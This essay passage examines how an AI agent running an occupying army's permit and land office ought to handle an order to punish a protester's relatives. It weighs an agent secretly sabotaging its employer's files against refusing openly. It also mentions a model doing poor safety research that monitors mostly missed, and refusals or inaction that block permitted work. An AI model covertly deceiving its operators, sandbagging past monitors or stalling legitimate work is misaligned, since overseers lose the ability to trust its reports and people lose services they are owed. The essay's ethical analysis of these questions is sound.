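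Even that can put a patient at risk, because whoever files his application also tells the army where he will be on a particular day. WHO's *Health Access Barriers for patients in the occupied Palestinian territory* (2020) describes the case of Mohammed Sawwali, a 35-year-old with colorectal cancer. On 14 September, Israeli forces arrested him at the crossing while he was travelling with his mother to East Jerusalem for chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They held him for 26 days without treatment, then returned him to Gaza, where he could not get it.

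An agent that belongs to the army cannot promise Lena that this won't happen to her, since the colonel can read its files. Neutrality better suits a second agent, run for applicants by an aid agency or a local lawyers' association on its own servers. It could prepare Lena's application, disclose only what the pass requires and warn her if Tomas's name makes the journey dangerous.

### Meet urgent needs, refuse grave harm

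Under the last rule, the agent considers what each mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. If it wrongly refuses Lena a pass, she misses a treatment that may not work as well later, whereas soldiers can still search her at the checkpoint if it wrongly gives her one. It records Josip's inheritance as a new entry and keeps the old ones, so a later court can check the transfer. It would not cancel a family's title or transfer the field to the army or to settlers, because land is very hard to return once somebody has built a house on it. It also would not help identify who marched with Tomas.

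Under the rule, the agent keeps issuing hospital passes without having to decide whether the occupation is lawful or whether anyone consented to it. At worst, the agent issues passes for fifty years, so patients reach hospital and welders reach the shipyard, but the army never faces the disorder that might persuade it to leave.

Caution about permanent changes can also hurt residents. In 1968 Israel suspended the registration of land titles in the West Bank, after landowners had registered only about a third of the land. It later declared large unregistered areas to be state land. A family with unregistered land needed a permanent entry in the land registry, and an agent that avoided all permanent changes would not have made one.

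The army can also divide a serious harm into small steps. Refusing Mira's permit for one month is reversible, but if the army does it twelve times in a row, she loses her job. The agent would have to judge the refusals together instead of one at a time.

Even so, this rule gives the best results in the colonel's case, especially if the agent also follows the law's ban on collective penalties and is as honest with applicants as a trustee must be. The agent may prolong the occupation, but so might one that followed the law or acted as a trustee. The main remedy is to plan from the start how the agent's work will end.

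### When doing nothing is also a refusal

A model can do harm by doing nothing, though developers usually treat refusal as the safe choice. In a permit regime, nobody may travel until somebody issues a pass, so an agent that rejects the colonel's order and then stops work keeps Lena at home just as one that obeys would.

The developer and the army can prevent this by agreeing, before the agent starts, on what happens if nobody acts. A hospital pass could be issued automatically on a doctor's referral unless a named officer signs a refusal, with reasons, before the appointment. Work permits could renew automatically on the same terms. Land records should stay as they are until somebody makes a decision that the owner can contest. Then, if the agent declines the order, Lena travels on Thursday, and the colonel has to refuse 39 people himself. If the army won't accept these defaults, the developer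 has a good reason not to sign the contract.

The agent should not go further and quietly drop Tomas's cousins from the list, though some people would want it to. Georg Duckwitz saved thousands of Danish Jews by leaking a secret, but he understood the situation, risked his own life and acted once. An agent that deceives its employer whenever it feels sure of itself could do so in thousands of files and be wrong in many of them. Residents could not tell its sabotage from a malfunction, just as OpenAI's monitors mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research. Training a model to lie to an abusive army may also lead it to lie to legitimate employers, such as hospitals.

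If the colonel ordered the agent to prepare a deportation, an open refusal might save nobody, while a secret warning might save many. A developer that insists on openness should therefore be very careful about which rulers it supplies, because once installed, the agent will not give a secret warning, as Duckwitz did.

### What applicants and outsiders should see

If the colonel himself refuses Lena, the notice should name him and say that he refused because her nephew organised a march. The agent should not write "security grounds" when it knows this is false. If the army forbids the agent to give the reason, it can write that the office has withheld it, so that Lena at least knows there is something to challenge. The army may have to hide an informer's name, but it doesn't need to keep secret a march the whole town saw.

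Records are useful to outsiders only if they count the same things in the same way. The bodies filing applications for patients in Gaza in September 2020 reported a total of 303 applications and 260 approvals, an approval rate of 86%. But 51 of the approvals came from two bodies that did not report how many applications they had made. Without those approvals the rate is 69%, and some patients may still be counted twice. WHO declined to calculate an overall rate and gave only the rate for the two organisations whose records matched, which was 71%.

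The records must also show which requests went unanswered. That month WHO requested permits for 155 people to accompany patients. Israel denied 5 of them, or 3%, but another 73 had received no answer by the day of the appointment. An office that published only its denials would appear to have approved nearly everyone, when half the companions had no permit in time. The agent should therefore log an unanswered request as a refusal once the appointment has passed.

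Appeals need a person with the power to reverse the decision and enough time to read the file. At half an hour a case, an officer can hear about 16 appeals in an eight-hour day, so five officers can hear 80. If the office may not refuse more people in a day than its officers could hear appeals from, the colonel has to find more officers before he can refuse more families. Lena's appeal has to be decided before Thursday, because a ruling on Friday would be too late for her treatment. The officers should answer to somebody other than the colonel, ideally outside the army.

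### Handing the office back

The temporary scheme in Gaza ended as planned. *After several months of no coordination, Palestinian Authority resumes referral* (2020), by the Palestinian news agency WAFA, reports that the Authority's liaison office resumed work on 24 November 2020. Until then WHO had continued to apply on patients' behalf, submitting 543 applications in the first 23 days of that month. The handover was unusually easy because WHO's role was narrow, WHO had always called the scheme temporary, and the office taking over already existed and had experienced staff.

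An AI agent can make itself much harder to replace, since it may be the only one that can find everything. The contract could set dates for local registrars to take over, one district at a time, with the agent checking their work at first and later only answering their questions. The office could run without the agent for one day each month to test whether people can still do the work themselves. Local staff would also need copies of the land and civil records that they can open without the army's software.

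A new government might use the list of Tomas's relatives to find the family of someone it considers a troublemaker or a collaborator. But if the army deletes the list, Lena loses her evidence that it punished her because of her nephew. A neutral body could hold a sealed copy for compensation claims and show each person only their own entry.

The army may also say that nobody is suitable to take over, and sometimes it will be partly right, because rival factions may both claim the ministry. That is a reason to hand over the least political work first. Few factions would object to hospitals managing their own referrals, and the agent could give up that task long before anyone settles who should run the police.

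### What gives the developer the right

Nobody in the territory elected the company that trained the agent, so the colonel could fairly ask why its engineers should decide which of his orders take effect. O'Keefe and colleagues regard AI developers as too narrow a group to choose everyone's values. They cite Google's image generator, which in 2024 produced images of racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and led critics to accuse the company of imposing its employees' politics.

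The objection is strongest against an agent that takes decisions away from the army, and much weaker against one that declines to carry them out. A builder who refuses to build a gallows is not claiming to govern the town. This is another reason for the agent to refuse openly instead of secretly issuing passes, which would use the army's authority without the army's permission.

The comparison with a builder works less well if there are only a few builders. If three companies supply nearly every capable agent and all withdraw on the same day, they could close the road to the hospital for a whole territory. A company in that position has power over residents, so it owes them notice and should keep urgent services going until someone else can take over.

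Developers can't avoid the choice by building an agent that obeys everyone, because that would favour whoever can afford to buy it. But they can take the agent's limits from rules they did not write. Every state has ratified the Geneva Conventions, so a developer that builds in the ban on collective penalties is holding the army to its own government's promise. The developer can also publish the limits in residents' languages and ask the territory's doctors, lawyers and elected councils to criticise them. Their criticism would not amount to consent, particularly if people are afraid to speak, but the developer could learn from it that a limit was hurting the people it was supposed to protect.

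Some armies also have a better case for occupying territory than others. Ukrainian forces in Kursk acted for an elected government that was defending its country, and a software company had no right to obstruct their ordinary work of keeping order. Even a lawful occupier may not punish a man's relatives because he marched. A developer that limits its agent's refusals to things no army may do needs very little authority of its own, but it still has to decide whether to sell the army an agent at all.
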